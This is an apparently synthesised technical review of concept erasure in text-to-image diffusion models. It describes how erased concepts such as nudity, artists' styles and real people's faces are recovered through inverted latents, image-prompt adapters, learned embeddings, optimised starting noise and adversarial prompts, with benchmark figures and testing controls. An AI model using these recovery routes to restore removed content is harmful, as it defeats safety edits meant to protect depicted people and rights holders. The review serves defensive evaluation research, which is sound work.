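# Concept erasure that resists recovery through images and latents

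## How a concept erased from prompts can return through images and latents

Concept erasure changes a trained text-to-image generator so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as a painter's style, a real person's face, a class of object, or nudity. These generators learned from very large collections of captioned images gathered from the web, so they can produce many things that the people who release them would rather leave out.

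The alternatives to erasure have weaknesses. Stability AI trained version 2.0 of its open model Stable Diffusion on data without explicit images, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, still counted 417 images with exposed body parts among its outputs for 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Filtering the finished images takes almost no compute, but anyone who has the code and the weights can turn the filter off. Editing the weights seemed to avoid both problems.

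Most erasure methods change what an image generator produces in response to a text prompt such as "Van Gogh", and this works fairly well for ordinary prompts. But image generators also accept other inputs. A model that no longer generates images in Van Gogh's style when prompted may still do so when the user supplies a Van Gogh painting, or starting noise computed from one.

### From noise to picture

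The research covered here mostly concerns latent diffusion models, introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Researchers usually test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although it is now an old model. An encoder compresses an image into a latent, a smaller block of numbers from which a decoder can rebuild the image with little visible loss. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the latent has 4 × 64 × 64 entries, about a forty-eighth as many as a 512 × 512 colour image. The diffusion process runs entirely on latents.

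Training starts from the clean latent z_0 of a real image and mixes it with random Gaussian noise ε:

z_t = α_t z_0 + σ_t ε

The index t marks how far the mixing has gone. At t = 0 the image is intact. As t rises, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows, until almost only noise is left at the last step, T. The denoiser, a network with weights θ, takes z_t, t and an encoding c of the caption, and outputs a prediction ε_θ(z_t, c, t) of the noise. Training minimises the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖². *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same mixing formula also covers newer flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3. In these models, α_t equals 1 − σ_t, and the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise.

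Every noise prediction is implicitly a guess at the finished picture. Solving the mixing formula for z_0 gives

estimate of z_0 = (z_t − σ_t ε_θ) / α_t

so a change in the predicted noise moves the picture towards which the process is heading. Erasure by retraining works through this lever.

To generate an image, the sampler draws a random z_T and applies the denoiser repeatedly, often for 50 steps, removing part of the predicted noise each time. The decoder then turns the result into pixels. z_T doesn't have to be random, and sampling doesn't have to begin at T, so someone who runs the model can put in any latent at any step. Some samplers are also deterministic, so the same starting latent and prompt always produce the same picture, and the process can run approximately in reverse.

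### Where the text enters

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, a network built mainly from convolutions, which combine each patch of the latent with its neighbours. Between the convolutions sit attention layers, and these come in two kinds. Cross-attention brings in the prompt. A text encoder converts the words into vectors, and the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the queries Q come from the image features, the keys K and values V come from the text, and d is the length of a key. Each position in the image receives a weighted mixture of the values attached to the words. Self-attention uses the same arithmetic with image features on both sides, so that it relates parts of the picture to one another. The words reach the U-Net through cross-attention and nowhere else.

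In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to identify an animal or a colour from attention maps alone, with ten possible answers in each case. Average accuracy for the five animals they report was between 93% and 98% from cross-attention maps, and between 36% and 59% from self-attention maps. For colours, accuracy from self-attention maps never passed 19%. Self-attention maps do hold outline and layout. When the researchers copied a source picture's self-attention maps into every layer during a new generation, the new picture kept the old structure and the edit requested in the prompt failed.

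That last result matters for erasure because it shows image structure overriding words. Gandikota and colleagues found something similar when they compared two car pictures. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention contributed to its features either way, so much of the process that generates a car does not depend on the word.

### Guidance, and what remains without a prompt

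Generators of this type rarely use the denoiser's prediction as it stands. They use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the procedure replaces the caption with an empty one at random, so that a single network learns two predictions: a conditional prediction ε_c for a given prompt, and an unconditional prediction ε_u for no prompt at all. At each sampling step the sampler combines them:

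ε_guided = ε_u + s(ε_c − ε_u)

Ho and Salimans write the rule as (1 + w)ε_c − wε_u, which is equivalent when s = 1 + w. The difference ε_c − ε_u is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image, and s, commonly 7.5, amplifies that shift.

If the prompt is empty, ε_c and ε_u are equal, so the bracket is zero, s has no effect, and the process uses only ε_u. The cross-attention layers still run, but on the encoding of an empty text, which contains no concept name.

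Starting from random noise, the unconditional prediction ε_u produces an arbitrary picture that will seldom show the erased concept, so a casual test does not reveal it. But the original training taught the network to denoise every picture in its data, including pictures of the concept. Unless erasure has altered that ability, ε_u will still restore the concept from a latent that already contains traces of it.

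### Erasure that depends on the text

The method known as ESD, for Erased Stable Diffusion, shows how an erasure can leave that ability in place. Gandikota and colleagues start from a wish about probabilities: an image should become less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept c. Writing θ* for the frozen original weights and η for the strength of the effect, they ask for

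P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c | x)^η

Bayes' rule and the known link between noise predictions and gradients of log-probability turn this into a training target for the new model:

ε_θ(z_t, c, t) ← ε*_u − η(ε*_c − ε*_u)

The starred terms come from the frozen model. The right-hand side is the guidance formula with s replaced by −η, which is why the method is called negative guidance. Training uses the concept's name but no images. In each round, the model being trained generates a partly denoised image for the prompt c, and the frozen model predicts the noise in it with and without c. The update then moves the trained model's prediction for c towards the right-hand side. A thousand updates are enough.

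If training succeeds perfectly and leaves ε_u unchanged, then with η = 1 and s = 7.5 the guided prediction for the concept's name becomes ε_u − 7.5(ε*_c − ε*_u). The name now steers the image away from the concept as strongly as it used to steer toward it. For an empty prompt, the model still returns ε_u. In practice, the two predictions share weights, so changing one disturbs the other, but no term in the objective requires ε_u to change. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that text-conditioned supervision alone does not explicitly constrain generation without text.

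Another gap probably arises because the partly denoised images used in training come from the model that is losing the concept. As the erasure takes hold, fewer of these images will show the concept, so the loss will seldom apply to latents that plainly show it, which are the kind an image of the concept supplies.

ESD has two main variants, which train different weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt contains his name and barely affects other artists. ESD-u trains all the other layers, and erasing Van Gogh this way also removes parts of the style from other painters' work. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears in response to prompts that never mention it. ESD-u changes the layers that handle image structure, but its loss still targets the prediction for the concept's prompt.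 The choice of which weights to train is separate from the choice of which prediction the loss constrains, and a defence against image inputs depends on both.

Closed-form methods skip training and solve directly for new cross-attention projections, the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents UCE, in which the new matrices map the vector for an artist's name to the output that "art" used to give, while preserving the outputs for a list of other concepts. *Empty SPACE* (2026) edits the same matrices but makes the result sparse. Such edits can miss even ordinary paraphrases. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that still draws jeeps after "car" has been erased.

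Liu and Zhang (2025) state the common limitation formally in *Erased or Dormant?*. This kind of erasure aims to make the probability of generating concept images zero for every prompt in a limited target set, so the guarantee does not cover any input outside that set.

### Routes that do not need the concept's name

The simplest such input is an ordinary image. Image-to-image editing encodes a picture, adds a moderate amount of noise and lets the model denoise the result; SDEdit is the best-known early version. Sampling begins at a middle value of t, where the term α_t z_0 still carries the layout and much of the content of the source. If the source shows the erased concept, the denoiser receives a noisy picture of that concept, and it was trained to restore noisy pictures. The concept enters through the denoiser's main input, so convolution and self-attention act on it directly. Lu, Kriplani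 and colleagues (2025) tested a similar route in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. They ran the original model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, then used the erased model for the rest. A model erased with UCE completed a Van Gogh after only five steps by the original model. They also masked part of an image of the concept and had the erased model fill it in, with the rest of the image as a cue.

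An inverted latent holds the same information at the start of sampling. It comes from running a deterministic sampler in reverse, from a real image to the starting latent that would have produced it. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) note in *M-ErasureBench* that photo editors use the technique for harmless purposes. The latent looks much like plain noise, yet sampling forwards from it reproduces the image or something close to it.

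When the user has supplied the picture, returning it proves little about what the model can do unaided. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) therefore apply a stricter criterion in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. After a successful erasure, a starting latent that yields a good image of the concept should be improbable under the Gaussian distribution from which the sampler normally draws. Across nine erasure methods, they found starting latents that produced high-quality images of the concept and had likelihoods overlapping those of latents for unrelated images. This suggests that erasure had not moved the concept to a low-probability region of the latent space, though it does not show that random sampling will often find these latents.

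An attacker can also search for the starting noise. Li and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and adjust only the initial latent until the erased model behaves more like the original. In their illustration, a model that no longer draws parachutes in normal use draws one again. Unlike an attack that pairs an inverted latent with an empty prompt, this one uses a prompt that describes the concept, and the edited ε_c is used at every step. A defence that repaired only ε_u might not stop it. A related attack, RECALL, searches over the encoded image instead of the starting noise.

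A concept can also return through an image prompt. An image-prompt adapter is an added module that lets a picture condition the model alongside the text or in place of it. The standard example is *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into a common space, summarises the picture. A small projection converts the summary into a few vectors, and new cross-attention layers feed these in beside the text layers. The adapter has its own key and value matrices, so editing the text projections does not change them. The base model stays frozen while the adapter trains, and the finished adapter also works on other models fine-tuned from the same base. An erased model is often one of these, so the person erasing a concept may have no control over the adapter that someone attaches later.

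A learned embedding passes through the text layers but can still recover an erased concept. Textual inversion, a personalisation technique, freezes the model and optimises an artificial word vector until the model can denoise a set of reference images well when that vector is in the prompt. The vector then works like a word for whatever the images show. An edit such as UCE sets the response to listed text vectors and tries to keep the rest of the mapping unchanged. The learned vector need not lie near the concept's name, so it can fall in the part of the mapping that the edit tried to preserve.

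### What a defence has to achieve

| Route | Where it enters | What a defence must change |
|---|---|---|
| Partly noised concept image | The denoiser's latent input, midway through sampling | Predictions on half-finished pictures of the concept, under any prompt or none |
| Inverted latent | The same input, at the start of sampling | The path from that latent to the concept image, including the path that ε_u alone drives |
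| Optimised starting noise | The same input, usually with a prompt | Predictions over a region of starting latents wide enough that a search fails |
| Image prompt | Added cross-attention layers | The response to image features, in the adapter, its encoder or the layers that follow |
| Learned embedding | The text cross-attention layers | The response to a whole region of text vectors, whatever words lie in it |

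A defence also has to hold on all of these routes. Li and colleagues frame the problem as maximising erasure under normal prompts while limiting both the change to everything else and recovery under the strongest attack tested. Because the recovery limit applies to the strongest attack, excellent results on four routes cannot make up for a poor result on the fifth. The two limits also conflict. Lu and colleagues distinguish methods that steer the model away from a concept from methods that destroy its ability to produce the concept, and in their tests the models that best withstood optimised inputs often did worse on unrelated concepts.

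Researchers often measure that damage with FID and CLIP score. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better. Both are usually computed on 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Xiang and colleagues report an FID of 14.0 and a CLIP score of 26.6. In the UCE experiments, unedited Stable Diffusion scored 14.49 and 31.32, so CLIP scores in particular are comparable only within one study. After UCE erased 100 artists, the scores stayed close to those of the unedited model (15.09 and 30.08), but after it erased 500 they were much worse (72.40 and 21.06). Both measures average over everyday scenes, so they could easily miss the loss of one neighbouring style or one similar face.

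How much a recovery test proves depends on the tester's access to the erased model. In white-box testing, the tester has the model's weights and can compute an embedding or a latent on it directly. In black-box testing, the tester lacks those weights, so Weng and colleagues use the unerased model of the same architecture as a surrogate, computing the embedding or latent there and transferring it to the erased model. With learned embeddings, recovery fell by more than half in the black-box setting for all three erasure methods they tested. With inverted latents and an empty prompt, recovery for UCE was about 95% in both settings. This would be expected if an edit to the text projections leaves ε_u almost unchanged, because a latent computed on the original model would then work just as well on the erased one. Where the original weights are public, as with Stable Diffusion, anyone can obtain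 the surrogate.

A user who has the model's weights can choose the starting latent, attach an adapter, remove any intervention that runs during sampling, and train the model further. Liu and Zhang used a short round of fine-tuning to restore concepts that ESD and UCE had removed, which contradicts the 2023 claim by Gandikota and colleagues that ESD was safe to distribute because users could not circumvent it even with the weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can prevent recovery more easily because it decides which inputs to accept, and it can close the image and latent routes by accepting only text. If it then adds image editing or image prompts, some of those routes reopen, and the erasure itself has to withstand them.

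## How recovery without text is measured

Testing an erasure against prompts is fairly simple. The tester types the concept's name and the model starts from random noise, so anything recognisable in the output came from the model. With an image or an inverted latent, the input already contains the concept, so the tester also has to work out how much of the output came from the model.

### One benchmark for prompts, embeddings and latents

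Weng and colleagues released M-ErasureBench in December 2025 to compare these inputs on one scale. The concepts are the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The benchmark tests three erasure methods, ESD, UCE and Receler, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Only Receler trains against adversarial prompts, which are optimised to bring the concept back. For each class, five short prompt templates and 30 random seeds give 150 images. The concept reproduction rate is the share of images in which an object detector, GroundingDINO, detects the class.

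The five scenarios are text prompts, learned embeddings with white-box and black-box access, and inverted latents with the same two kinds of access. Weng and colleagues ran the inverted latents with four prompts: an empty one, "image", "object" and the name of the erased class.

| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
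| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, black-box, from slightly noisy reference images | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Inverted latent, white-box, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted latent, white-box, "image" | 70.7% | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Inverted latent, white-box, "object" | 55.7% | 47.9% | 56.9% |
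| Inverted latent, white-box, class name | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| Inverted latent, black-box, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent, black-box, "image" | 40.7% | 58.9% | 44.8% |
| Inverted latent, black-box, "object" | 53.1% | 36.9% | 54.4% |
| Inverted latent, black-box, class name | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

With plain prompts, the unerased model shows the class in 96.1% of images, so all three methods remove most of these appearances. The averages combine very different rates for individual classes. Receler brings the rate below 9% for six of the ten classes but leaves it at 50.7% for automobiles. Weng and colleagues suggest this may be because cars differ so much from one another.

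Receler does better than ESD and UCE when the attack uses text. Adversarial prompts do not raise its rate, and neither do embeddings learned on the original model. Embeddings learned on Receler's own weights raise it to 56.0%, ranging from 18% for birds to 92% for dogs. But with an inverted latent and an empty prompt, white-box recovery reaches 94.4%, about the same as for ESD and UCE. Adversarial training on text evidently did little to change the prediction the model makes without a prompt.

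Rates of 94% or 95% are close to the maximum, because the detector finds the class in only 96.1% of the reference images, which come from the unerased model.

The lower rates for the other prompts are harder to explain. Changing the empty prompt to "object" lowers the white-box rate for UCE from 94.9% to 47.9%, although nobody erased the word "object". Guidance, which acts only when there is a prompt, may cause much of this drop by pushing the process off the path that the latent encodes. It would do the same on an unerased model. Weng and colleagues give no rates for the unerased model with embeddings or latents, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from erasure.

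The gap for UCE is even larger with the class name: 91.2% when the erased model computes the latent, and 34.7% when the original model does. In the white-box case, the same edited network computes the latent from the image and generates an image from that latent, so its changed response to the name probably cancels out.

An attacker does not need the exact original model to compute a useful latent. In their supplement, Weng and colleagues computed latents on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran them through erased versions of 1.4 with an empty prompt. Recovery was 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. The rates for ESD and Receler were higher than with latents from the original 1.4, but the rate for UCE fell from 95.2%, contrary to the paper's statement that the mismatched model gives consistently higher rates.

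### How ordinary the recovered latents are

Random sampling may rarely draw the latents that bring a concept back. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that if an erased model's predictions still carry some signal of the concept at certain latents, sampling with added noise will produce the concept with nonzero probability. But that probability can be far too small for any user to notice.

Rusanovsky and colleagues measured how unusual the latents are for six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a freshwater fish). Not all of their nine erasure methods cover every concept. For each image of an erased concept, they computed a starting latent on the erased model, ran the model forwards from it and compared the result with the image. They supplied the image's caption as guidance, so this is not a text-free probe, in which the model receives no prompt.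 The average peak signal-to-noise ratio between the two pictures, where higher means closer, exceeded 25 decibels for every method and concept.

They then computed the likelihood of each latent z under the standard Gaussian distribution. For a latent with k entries, the negative log-likelihood is

−log p(z) = (k/2) log 2π + ½‖z‖²

Only the length of z varies in this formula, so the measure ignores the latent's direction. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has k = 16,384, and a random draw scores about 23,300, with a standard deviation of about 90. A latent with a lower score is formally more likely, but not necessarily better. Rusanovsky and colleagues point out that the all-zero latent has the lowest possible score, about 15,000, but generates a poor picture because such inputs almost never occurred in the denoiser's training.

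For this reason they compare whole sets of latents. One set, E, comes from images of the erased concept, and the other, R, from COCO photographs of other things. The relative distance is

d = EMD(E, N) / EMD(R, N)

where N stands for random draws and EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how much one histogram of scores must shift to match another. A value near 1 means that latents for the erased concept are about as ordinary as latents for unrelated photographs. Successful erasure should give a high value, and a made-up example of good forgetting in the paper scores 43. The highest value that Rusanovsky and colleagues measured was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes.

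Erasure accounts for little of even that value. In an earlier version of the paper, Rusanovsky and colleagues report 2.43 for ESD on parachutes and 2.17 for the model before erasure. Reconstruction quality also changes little after erasure. For tench, all seven erased models and the original reach 31.41 decibels, and a classifier recognises the fish in 76% to 78% of the erased models' outputs and in 78% of the original's. These scores could mean either that erasure left the model's knowledge of tench almost untouched or that the procedure returns whatever picture the tester supplies.

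A single image can also come from many starting latents. Rusanovsky and colleagues found at least ten latents for each of five images per concept, starting each search from a different unrelated photograph. For tench, the latents had an average cosine distance of about 0.74, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means no relation. A defence that blocked known latents one by one would therefore miss others that produce nearly the same image.

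This is weaker evidence that the denoiser remembers the concept. Much of the variety among the latents comes from the decoder, which can turn quite different clean latents into almost the same image, and these erasure methods do not aim to change the decoder. The unerased model's latents are also about as far apart.

### Information from the supplied image

The main objection to all these tests is that a good reconstruction may come from the supplied image. Each step of a deterministic sampler rescales the latent and adds a multiple of the predicted noise, and inversion applies the same operation backwards. When the same network runs in both directions and its predictions change little between neighbouring steps, sampling removes what inversion added. This can happen even if the predictions are useless, in which case the starting latent has stored the picture.

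Rusanovsky and colleagues came close to this problem when they cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and put the result through a model with churches erased. The model returned a rough version of the scramble, although it is unlikely to have learned anything about shuffled churches. In defence of their measure, they note that it did distinguish the scramble from the intact church. The reconstruction scored only 15 decibels, and the latent's negative log-likelihood was 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church. A random draw would very rarely score as high as 23,890.

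Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, tested the objection with a randomly initialised U-Net, which has the same architecture as a real denoiser but has not been trained on any images. They inverted 50 Van Gogh pictures and 50 pictures of Taylor Swift on it, using an empty prompt, and sampled forwards again. Classifiers recognised Van Gogh's style in 48% of the outputs and Taylor Swift in 86%, so recognisable outputs alone don't show that a network has retained a concept. The group's more accurate inversion method, from the conference paper *TINA* (2026), raised these figures to 60% and 88%.

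### The energy check

The paths through the random network look wrong in one respect that a tester can measure. Xiang and colleagues call the squared length of a latent, ‖z_t‖², its energy. The mixing formula z_t = α_t z_0 + σ_t ε predicts what the energy should be at each noise level. Squaring it gives

‖z_t‖² = α_t²‖z_0‖² + 2α_t σ_t (z_0 · ε) + σ_t²‖ε‖²

The noise has mean zero, so the middle term averages to nothing. Each of the D entries of the noise contributes 1 on average to ‖ε‖², so the expected energy is

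m_t = α_t²‖z_0‖² + σ_t² D

and the variance is

v_t = 4α_t²σ_t²‖z_0‖² + 2σ_t⁴ D

The score r_t = (‖z_t‖² − m_t) / √v_t then gives the distance between the observed and expected energy in standard deviations.

A clean latent has less energy than pure noise, so the energy should rise along the path from the picture to the starting latent. It rises at roughly the predicted rate on the trained model but falls on the random network, where r_t drops to extreme negative values.

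*TINA+* therefore adds a penalty to the search for a path:

max(0, −r_t − 10)²

The penalty is zero unless the energy falls more than ten standard deviations below its expected value. Near the noisy end of the path in Stable Diffusion 1.4, that threshold is about 11% below the expected value. The penalty applies only to low energy because valid paths on the trained model also stray slightly from the expected value, while spurious paths lose energy. With the penalty, the recovery rate on the random network fell to 0% for both Van Gogh and Taylor Swift. With a different change to the search and no penalty, the rates were 28% and 60%, respectively.

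The final energy also determines the likelihood in Rusanovsky and colleagues' work. Under their formula, a starting latent with too little energy counts as more probable than a typical random draw, so a test that rejected only improbable latents would accept it. The energy check detects such latents and also examines the intermediate steps.

The energy condition is still weak, because it constrains only one number per step, and a path can have the right energy and be implausible in other ways. The random network is also an extreme comparison, because it has learned nothing about images, while an erased model lacks at most one concept. A model trained on millions of photographs but no churches would still have learned about walls, windows and sky, and might well invert and reconstruct a picture of a church with normal energy. Xiang and colleagues did not test such a model, so their control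 rules out recovery by a random network but does not separate knowledge of the concept from general knowledge of images.

### Results across twelve erasure methods

Xiang and colleagues applied the probe to twelve erasure methods, testing each only on the kinds of concept its developers meant it to erase. Each row below covers eight methods, but the eight differ between nudity, style and objects. The figures are attack success rates, the share of attempts in which a classifier detects the erased concept in the output. For comparison, the table includes UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises adversarial prompts and had the highest average of the five text attacks. The last two columns show results for STEREO, an erasure method that trains against adversarial text inputs.

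| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk, average | *TINA+*, average | *TINA+*, range | UnlearnDiffAtk on STEREO | *TINA+* on STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.5% | 91.7% | 73.7–100% | 25.4% | 97.5% |
| Van Gogh's style | 46.9% | 66.8% | 46–74% | 0% | 46% |
| Church | 49.8% | 89.5% | 78–94% | 10% | 78% |
| Garbage truck | 39.3% | 79.3% | 66–90% | 6% | 66% |
| Parachute | 56.8% | 88.5% | 80–94% | 6% | 80% |
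| Tench | 32.3% | 75.0% | 64–82% | 2% | 66% |

The gap between text attacks and *TINA+* is widest for the methods that resist text attacks best. Against AdvUnlearn, which also uses adversarial training, UnlearnDiffAtk recovers Van Gogh in 2% of attempts and *TINA+* in 68%. After STEREO erased Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert, none of the five text attacks recovered any of them, but *TINA+* recovered them in 94%, 46% and 64% of attempts. Learned embeddings also rarely succeeded against STEREO, recovering Van Gogh in 4% of attempts and tench in 2%.

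The problem also extends beyond U-Nets. Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, a transformer-based generator. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, but the probe recovered them for 42 of 50 images.

These comparisons somewhat favour *TINA+*. A text attack has to get the model to generate the picture from what it learned in training, whereas the probe starts from a latent computed from the picture. Even so, UnlearnDiffAtk did better in a few cases where the erasure was weak, such as Van Gogh's style after the adapter method SPM (88% against 74%).

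Xiang and colleagues also plotted the starting latents for four objects in models edited with ESD. The latents did not separate by object, but the activations they produced in the middle of the network formed a cluster for each object. This is consistent with the models still having knowledge of the concepts. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison model that had never seen the concepts, because a trained network usually responds differently to pictures of different things.

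### Controls for testing a defence

The tables for *TINA+* have no row for the unerased model, so the Van Gogh results are hard to judge. Six of the eight methods score between 68% and 74%. If the probe would score only about 72% on the original model, those six erasures barely changed its score, and STEREO's 46% is a real reduction.

The ceiling can be low for styles. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), a study of six erasure methods and 13 concepts, Shi, Wei and colleagues ran the original model on the same test prompts as the erased ones. Their detectors recognised objects in 100% of its images but styles in only 71%. For Monet's style the rate was 47%, so a defence that cut recovery to 45% would have achieved almost nothing.

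A test that supplies an image also needs to be run on a random network, to measure how much the procedure recovers from a model with no knowledge. Probes that supply other information need an equivalent control. Shi and colleagues add a fixed direction to an erased model's internal activations while it generates. They derive this direction from the original model's response to the concept, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In their more successful configuration, the concept returned in an average of 40% of images, compared with 2% with random directions of equal strength and 4% with directions for a different concept.

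So the recovery was specific to the concept, but the direction carries information from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt does not mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much the erased model retained and how much the probe supplied.

A defence can score 0% on recovery because it has damaged the model's ability to reconstruct any picture. Running the same inversion on ordinary, unrelated photographs before and after the defence would reveal this. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025), which also uses inversion to study what erased models retain, describes one method that removed nudity thoroughly, but the model also lost much of its knowledge of other classes and kept generating a clothed person.

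The classifier used to count recoveries can also give misleading results. Shi and colleagues found outputs with cat fur but no cat, and others with painterly texture but not the still life the prompt requested. Some of their apparent recoveries of Seurat's style depended on whether the classifier could choose "pointillism" instead. For one case, cats erased with UCE, they asked three people to judge a sample of images. The raters found both a recognisable cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 images made with the concept's direction, and in 1 of 20 made with a random direction.

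In the scrambled-church test, Rusanovsky and colleagues put the patches back in order. The resulting image's classifier score for "church" was about 0.0001, down from 0.99, but its CLIP similarity to the word was only 10% lower than the original photograph's. A second classifier of a different kind, or a sample of human judgements, would expose such disagreements between measures.

A low recovery rate can also result from a weak attack. Receler seemed almost immune to learned embeddings until the attacker learned them on Receler's own weights. Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing which layers to alter. One recovered the concept in 22 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, and the other in 37. For ESD-u, the version of ESD that leaves cross-attention unchanged, the count went from none to five.

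A fair test uses an attack adapted to the defence. If the defence changes the weights, the tester should compute latents and embeddings with the changed weights. If the defence acts during sampling, as IRECE from Weng and colleagues does, the attack should run with the defence on and account for its effect. If training used one kind of attack, the test should include another.

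## Training on image pairs with and without the concept

An image can bring back an erased concept, so one response is to train the erasure on images instead of words. The crudest method adds noise to an image of the concept and reverses the usual training objective, so that the denoiser gets worse at predicting that noise. This training uses no prompt, so rewording a prompt doesn't help an attacker.

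A picture of the concept also shows many other things. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun et al., 2024) gives the example of a naked woman in a forest. The denoising error for this image, ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖², is a single number for the whole latent, so it doesn't mark the nudity as the part to forget. Raising the error makes the model worse at nudity, but also at women, forests and photographic realism. Using more images of the concept only partly solves this, because if all of them show people, the loss still does nothing to preserve the model's ability to draw people.

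Suppose one image shows a nude woman in a forest, and a second shows the same woman in the same forest, but dressed. Training can push the model away from the first image and towards the second. The effects on whatever the two images have in common roughly cancel, leaving mostly the effect on the nudity. How well this works depends on how closely the images match and on the loss that compares them.

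### SafeGen's blurred targets

*SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The second image in each pair is a copy of the first in which an existing network has covered the exposed parts of the body with a thick mosaic. Each pair is combined with an everyday photograph of people, and training uses 100 of these triplets.

Training changes only the query, key and value matrices of the self-attention layers. Self-attention covers the whole picture, which should help the model locate the areas to obscure. Li and colleagues report that this worked better than training all the layers that do not handle text. The prompt stays blank, so training acts on the unconditional prediction ε_u.

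The first of two losses takes a noisy latent of the nude image and trains the model to denoise it into the mosaic version. Write z_0ⁿ for the clean latent of the nude image and z_0ᵐ for that of the mosaic image. Setting the model's implied estimate of the finished picture equal to z_0ᵐ gives the noise it must predict:

target = ε + (α_t / σ_t)(z_0ⁿ − z_0ᵐ)

The model therefore learns to treat the nudity as part of the noise. Outside the mosaic, the two latents are nearly the same, so the target there is close to the ordinary one. The published loss omits the factor α_t / σ_t because it treats a noisy latent as the clean latent plus a sum of noises. The second loss is the usual denoising error on the everyday photographs. It has a weight of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the first.

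Li and colleagues argue that if the unconditional process cannot restore nudity, an unsafe prompt cannot produce it either. The guidance formula does not quite support this, because it gives ε_u a coefficient of 1 − s, which is −6.5 at s = 7.5. A change in ε_u alone would therefore push the guided prediction in the opposite direction. The method probably works because the conditional and unconditional predictions use the same self-attention weights. If training shifts both by the same amount, the guided prediction also shifts by that amount.

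The main measure is the nudity removal rate, the percentage reduction in exposed body parts found by the automatic detector NudeNet. On prompts made by captioning real explicit images, SafeGen reduced the count from 4,533 to 27, a removal rate of 99.4%, compared with 74.4% for ESD. On I2P, a collection of prompts people had written and shared online, SafeGen's rate was 92.7%. Ordinary generation hardly changed, with FID on COCO captions going from 20.05 to 20.31 and CLIP score from 24.56 to 24.33.

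In the main results, SafeGen alone has a rate of 98.2% on adversarial prompts from the SneakyPrompt attack, but this figure is less certain than the other headline figures. A later comparison gives 92.8% for SafeGen alone and 98.2% for SafeGen combined with the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers sampling away from unsafe text. The main results may therefore include the combined figure by mistake, although another run of SafeGen alone, with one image per prompt, reached 99.0%.

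Other groups have found somewhat lower rates. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports rates between about 59% and 92%, depending on the set of adversarial prompts. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports 93% on two further prompt sets. Xiang and colleagues observed that NudeNet often flags censored images as explicit, so its counts may overstate how much explicit content remains after SafeGen.

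Critics object mainly that the mosaic teaches the model to hide something without showing what should be there instead. Park and colleagues add that training on blurred images may harm the model's general ability to generate images. *PromptSafe* (2025) describes SafeGen's outputs as often "semantically void or vague", and Meng and colleagues show a case in which a bedroom also lost detail.

Two results support the objection indirectly. In a study with 82 participants, Li and colleagues compared SafeGen with the tool that made its training targets, which puts a mosaic on finished images. Participants considered 45.83% of the tool's images explicit, but only 0.07% of SafeGen's. SafeGen's outputs therefore seem to obscure more than its training targets. Meng and colleagues also found that SafeGen reduced the share of unsafe images for violent prompts from 32% to 13%, although its training data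 covered only nudity. One possible explanation is that the edit degrades many pictures of people.

SafeGen shows little sign of such damage on ordinary prompts. The participants judged that it had wrongly censored fewer than 1.4% of 1,500 harmless images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can obscure nude sculptures, and say that adding pictures of such sculptures to the everyday photographs reduces the problem.

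### How DUO makes its pairs

Park and colleagues replace the mosaic with a realistic picture. Their method, Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), uses the generator itself to make both images. Swapping the unsafe word for a safe one and generating again did not work well, because the new picture often differed in unrelated ways.

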